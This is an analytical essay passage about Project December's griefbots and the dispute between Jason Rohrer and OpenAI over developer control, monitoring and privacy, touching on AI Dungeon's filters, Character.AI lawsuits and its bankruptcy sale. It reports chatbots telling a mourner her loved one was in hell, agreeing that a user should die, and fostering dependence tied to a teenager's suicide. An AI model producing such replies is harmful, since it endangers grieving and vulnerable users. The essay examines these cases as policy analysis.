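The best-known account of a bad experience on Project December is in *Eternal You*, a 2024 documentary by Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck that follows several people who simulate the dead. Christi Angel used the site to talk to a simulation of a man she had loved. The bot told her that he was in hell, which frightened her. The filmmakers present the exchange as a warning about the business of simulating the dead.

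Rohrer objects that they edited it misleadingly. If the site still worked as it had for Barbeau, Angel's questions may also have helped steer the bot towards talk of hell, because they were part of the text it was continuing.

Misleading editing would be a fair complaint about the film as a portrait of the site. Fagone writes that some machine-learning people suspect enthusiasts of picking out GPT-3's best lines to make it look more human, and a filmmaker can just as easily pick out the worst. But the complaint does little to answer Angel, because a mourner who reads that someone she loved is in hell is not much comforted by whatever else the bot said. The reply was also consistent with how these bots normally work. Rohrer had set Barbeau's bot to pick its words partly at random, and dead men who speak from hell are familiar figures in the stories that language models learn from.

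In March 2021, Barbeau's bot also produced an eerie line: "I am going to haunt you forever :D". He took it as affection, and the grinning face supports that reading. Another mourner might have ended the chat. Rohrer thinks adults should be free to take that risk, but neither he nor they can know beforehand what the bot will generate or how they will react.

### People who did not choose the bot

Pereira could not consent to her simulation, because she died nearly eight years before Project December opened. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) distinguish simulations that people make of themselves from those that others make, and divide the second group by whether the dead person authorised them, for instance in a will. Someone who loved Pereira made her simulation, which is very different from a company copying a stranger for profit, but she had not authorised it. Krueger and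 Osler set aside the question of consent by assuming that the dead person agreed, so their defence of griefbots does not fully cover Pereira's case, which made griefbots famous.

Her family had no say in it either. Barbeau built the bot and posted part of a conversation on Reddit, under a pseudonym and without her surname, and told them only when the Chronicle asked him for an interview. They then agreed to his talking to a reporter, which is not the same as agreeing to the simulation.

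Pereira's mother, Karen, was glad if the chats had comforted Barbeau, but she avoided the transcript and did not want to talk to the bot. "Part of me is curious," she said, "but I know it's not her." Michaela, the youngest sister, still thought of Barbeau as part of the family. Amanda read the transcript and recognised something of her sister's texting style and bubbly personality, but doubted that this was a healthy way to cope with death. None of them reported being harmed, but Karen could avoid the bot only because Barbeau kept it to himself and shared just the transcripts. Kuyda, by contrast, released the Mazurenko bot to the public. Mazurenko's mother was grateful, while some of his friends had serious reservations.

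Many people outside such families also think the answer depends on circumstances. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 university-educated people in Guangdong, who were not selected for having used griefbots. Most interviewees neither approved nor disapproved outright, and said it depended on the mourner's readiness and vulnerability and on how the bot would be used. One doubted that a bot could represent a dead person's free will. This objection applies even if the person had agreed to be simulated, because they could not have known what the simulation would say.

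Two laws that might seem to apply give someone in Pereira's position little protection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, does not cover the personal data of the dead, though it lets member states make their own rules. California, where Rohrer lived when he opened the site, passed a law in 2024 against unauthorised digital replicas of dead people. It protects only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value, and covers only replicas of their voice or appearance in recordings and audiovisual works, so it does not apply to a typed imitation of a private person.

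## Should a model's developer decide what others may build with it?

In 2021 few laws covered chatbots that people confide in, so OpenAI set most of the rules for sites like Project December. Rohrer thought the company should not supervise what adults typed, while OpenAI held that it was responsible for what its model did on other people's websites. Evidence from the five years since supports OpenAI's concern about the danger to vulnerable users, as well as Rohrer's concern about the danger of storing their conversations.

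### Rohrer's case

Rohrer argued that adults should be free to choose what they type to a chatbot, because a person alone at a keyboard who knows the other party is software harms nobody else. On CodeNewbie, he called it ridiculous for anyone to act as "morality police" over it. He compared his site with stage mediums, who charge grieving people hundreds of dollars each and plant helpers in the lobby to pick up names. Project December cost $5 and told its users what they were getting. Even Rohrer's wife, who disliked the idea of selling such conversations, admitted that his site was better than the mediums.

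He also thought people tell a machine things they would hide from a friend because, as Futurism quotes him, "You can't be judged." A mourner who suspects that somebody may read the chat will leave out the shameful parts, which may be the ones they most need to say. If so, monitoring harms the conversation even when nobody misuses a transcript.

Rohrer's third argument was that strict rules block the most inventive uses. GPT-3 could play both Samantha and C41N because its training text contained almost everything people write, good and bad. If developers stripped out the ugly parts, Rohrer asked, who would play Hitler in an AI version of *Jojo Rabbit*, a comedy about a German boy whose imaginary friend is the dictator? Approval procedures can limit a model in a similar way, since a company can only approve uses that somebody has thought of. Rohrer had not planned on griefbots until a customer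 made one. After the cutoff he told anyone planning to build on GPT-3 to "STOP NOW", as Gadgets 360 reported, and accused OpenAI of destroying people's "life's work". He was angry, but any business that depends on a single supplier for its essential part does risk being cut off.

### The case for keeping control

When OpenAI opened the API in 2020, it said it would end access for uses found to cause "physical, emotional, or psychological harm". It admitted that it could not predict what people would build, so it preferred to start with narrow access and widen it, since it could not take back a model once others had downloaded it.

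*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this into a general theory. It compares AI developers to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen the orders in case a customer is trying to make a weapon. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise vet customers, watch for misuse, change the rules and withdraw access. It can also allow one use of a model and refuse another. Shevlane's example is a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The builder puts a few sample exchanges before the user's question, including one in which the bot declines to name a presidential candidate, and hopes that GPT-3 will continue the pattern. Project December's seed text used the same technique, but users wrote it themselves and could have the bot play anyone.

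That difference gave OpenAI its best argument. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes the most extreme open-ended application as one that simply wraps GPT-3 and passes its full abilities on to users, bypassing every other control. Project December came fairly close to this. Approving it without safeguards would have meant approving nearly anything users could do in a dialogue, and OpenAI could object to that without thinking there was anything wrong with griefbots.

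A supplier may also decline to sell. The Next Web's *I can’t believe I have to say this* (2021) had no objection to people doing what they liked with a chatbot, but also did not think OpenAI unimaginative for refusing to support this one. A refusal to sell is milder than a ban if the customer can buy something comparable elsewhere, but Rohrer could not in 2021.

Shevlane considers the objection that this concentrates power in companies with products to sell. He replies that open release doesn't distribute that power either, because it leaves each person free to use the model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He proposes that governments or independent bodies set the terms of access. The proposal is reasonable, but Rohrer had no such arrangement. OpenAI wrote the rules, judged his case and withdrew his access, and his users had no part in the process.

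This kind of control did catch real misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people, often for uses it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and the "roleplaying of racist fantasies". The worry about racist bots was therefore not just a pretext. But monitoring can miss misuse that looks innocent. Shevlane interviewed Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate who published GPT-3 self-help posts about once a day in the summer of 2020 without disclosing that a machine had written them. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Porr stopped by choice after two weeks, without any intervention from OpenAI. Griefbots pose a similar problem, because a mourner who is saying goodbye and one who cannot let go may type much the same things for weeks.

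### Filtering, storing and reading

Rohrer's users never had complete privacy, since their chats passed through OpenAI's servers and he could read the end of each one. They relied on both Rohrer and OpenAI to show restraint, though they had probably never considered OpenAI's access.

"Monitoring" covers practices that affect the user's privacy to very different degrees. A program can check a reply and block it without keeping a record. Somebody can later steal a stored log, sell it or demand it in court. When a person reads the chat, a stranger knows what the mourner said. Rohrer rejected OpenAI's demands as a whole, but his objection is much stronger against logs and human readers than against an automated filter.

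The text adventure AI Dungeon had just faced the same question. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that a new OpenAI monitoring system found some players typing words that led the game to generate sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude, the Utah company behind the game, to act at once. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* says instead that the company itself approached OpenAI after learning that players were publishing such stories. Latitude says it then had to choose between building its own filter in a hurry and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games.

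Latitude's filter went live on 26 April 2021, and Mitchell says players got no warning. It flagged harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". An algorithm wrongly banned some players, and some of those banned had not written the offending text. Staff also read private stories, which Latitude says OpenAI required. Members of the game's community later found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to train its version of the model, and Latitude says it then found some in OpenAI's base model too. Any rule that punishes users for a transcript can punish them for text the model wrote.

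Two leaks that spring bore out the players' fears. In April an outsider used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures. He analysed 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit words in 31 percent. In May about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor for OpenAI's data-labelling supplier who was helping to identify sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge. The second leak came from the safety review itself, so it is better evidence for Rohrer's position than anything he said in the interviews.

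The dispute ended in a compromise. Latitude stopped human review in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes Latitude's mid-August announcement of a new approach, agreed with OpenAI, that would wrongly flag fewer stories. The announcement came about two weeks before Rohrer received his final notice. Whether OpenAI would have accepted similar terms from him is unknown.

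Latitude has since adopted a method that would have suited Project December. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that its game generates several possible replies, discards any that break a fixed rule and shows the player another. Nobody reviews private play, and players face no penalty. Latitude uses this method only against the sexual exploitation of children, but Rohrer, whose code already checked every reply for repetition, could have used it to stop a bot from agreeing that a user should die.

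A filter of that kind would not detect a user slowly becoming dependent on a bot, because no single reply shows it. Somebody has to look at the pattern of use. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes two developers who built a chatbot for entertainment and closed it after finding that many of its users were suffering. Some were close to homelessness or had thoughts of self-harm, and a few chatted incessantly. Rohrer deliberately avoided looking at how people used his bots, so he could have had such users without knowing it.

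### Deaths and lawsuits

Few people would now call the idea of a dangerous chatbot laughable, as Rohrer did. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a breakdown. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the breakdown as closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a bot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward as legally arguable, without deciding whether they were true. Early in 2026 Character.AI settled several suits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. OpenAI also faces suits from families who say ChatGPT harmed their children.

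The suicide example that OpenAI put to Rohrer in 2021 now looks like foresight, although a settlement is not a finding that a chatbot caused a death, and suicide rarely has a single cause. The cases are weaker evidence about griefbots, because they mostly concern teenagers and services built for endless conversation, whereas Project December sold short-lived bots to people who had to pay first. Rohrer's argument was about consenting adults and does not cover a boy of 14. It therefore requires some way to tell adults from children, and a $5 payment is a poor way to do that.

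The lawsuits against OpenAI are also a reason not to put too much faith in developer control. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it at any time, but the company has still been sued.

State legislators have since set some of the rules. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Both require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. California also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Its law exempts video game characters only if they are limited to talking about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, so Project December's fictional computer terminal would probably not qualify.

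These duties fall on whoever runs the chatbot, which for Project December would have been Rohrer. OpenAI wanted some of the same things from him, but these duties were imposed by an elected legislature and apply whichever model the operator uses. An operator can probably meet them with automatic checks and a count of referrals, and neither law requires anyone to read a mourner's chats.

### The price of a chat log

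Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale, including its users' conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, citing the privacy policy in which the company had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." According to the states, the proposed contract did not oblige the buyer to follow that policy or honour deletion requests.

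In some of the chats, users discussed eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters. The chats came with users' profiles and internet addresses, and with the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. Such scores are meant to protect people, but in a bankruptcy they become part of a list of vulnerable people that can be sold. OpenAI had also asked Rohrer to start flagging conversations, and a one-man website can fail or be sold as easily as a large company.

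On 2 December Character.AI named the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, a firm that did not exist three weeks earlier and is backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, up from an opening offer of $10 million. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18. That meets the most serious complaint, but the sale still includes adults' chats. The court has yet to approve it, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state regulators are still resisting ahead of a hearing this month.

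Deleting everything would also cause problems, because a family that suspects a bot of encouraging a suicide needs the transcript to prove it. Users could keep their own copies, as Barbeau did when he exported his chats, while the company deletes its copy after a short time.

### OpenAI's rules after Rohrer

OpenAI soon gave up the pre-launch review that Project December had evaded. When it ended the waiting list in November 2021, it still reviewed applications before they went live, and it added a list of forbidden content. The list included sexual material because, as OpenAI (2021) explained, its system could not yet reliably tell harmful from acceptable use. According to the changelog in OpenAI's usage policies, from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. From 9 November they did not have to register one at all, and OpenAI said it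 would look for violations by "a combination of automated and manual methods".

Three weeks later the company released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of its own, so it evidently no longer considered open-endedness disqualifying in itself. Under the new system Rohrer could have launched without asking anyone, and OpenAI would have done much of the monitoring that he had refused to do. His users would have had no more privacy than if he had agreed to monitor them himself.

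The OpenAI policy that took effect on 29 October 2025 has no rule specifically for companions or griefbots. It forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and it lists impersonation beside fraud and scams. Barbeau's bot would probably be allowed under these rules, since he was its only user and knew what it was. The policy doesn't specify who could consent for someone who has died. It also forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which would make Lindemann's simulated grandmother, who recommends T-shirts, much harder to defend.

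OpenAI itself later adopted Rohrer's argument from choice for a time. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "erotica for verified adults", under what the company called the principle of treating adults like adults. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes his explanation that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful to everyone else. OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely on 26 March 2026. According to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, staff and investors had objected, and OpenAI wanted long-term research on sexual conversations and emotional attachment before it decided. Attachment had also been one of its reasons for refusing open-ended chatbots in 2021.

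The same report mentions that OpenAI now estimates whether users are under 18 from the way they use ChatGPT. To treat adults as adults, a company must first find out which users are adults, a difficulty Rohrer never had to face. The argument for letting users choose then conflicts with the argument for protecting their privacy.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI's refusal hurt Rohrer because the alternatives were weak. In practice, the size of large models kept outsiders from using them almost as effectively as OpenAI's rules did. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, the group that released GPT-J, told Shevlane that people complained they could not run even a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Leahy estimated that the hardware for a model of GPT-3's size would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

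Anyone can now download an open-weight model far better than GPT-3 and run one good enough for a convincing griefbot on a good home computer. Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* predicted in 2023 that open models would take over the services that companies like OpenAI would not provide. An app developer can also switch suppliers, as Latitude did after its quarrel with OpenAI. One company's refusal therefore does more to move a use elsewhere, perhaps to a site with no crisis referral or filter, than to prevent it.

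For a mourner, running a model on their own computer addresses Rohrer's privacy concern better than Project December did. The chats don't go to a company, so a contractor can't leak them and a bankruptcy court can't sell them. Nobody can end the conversation by closing an account, which Pereira's sister Amanda had feared. But nobody can correct the model if it does harm, either, and the new laws on companion chatbots have no separate operator to regulate when users run the model themselves.

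Few mourners are likely to go to that trouble. Most will probably use a general chatbot that is readily available, as most of Li and Lan's interviewees did. The company that runs the chatbot still decides what it will do.
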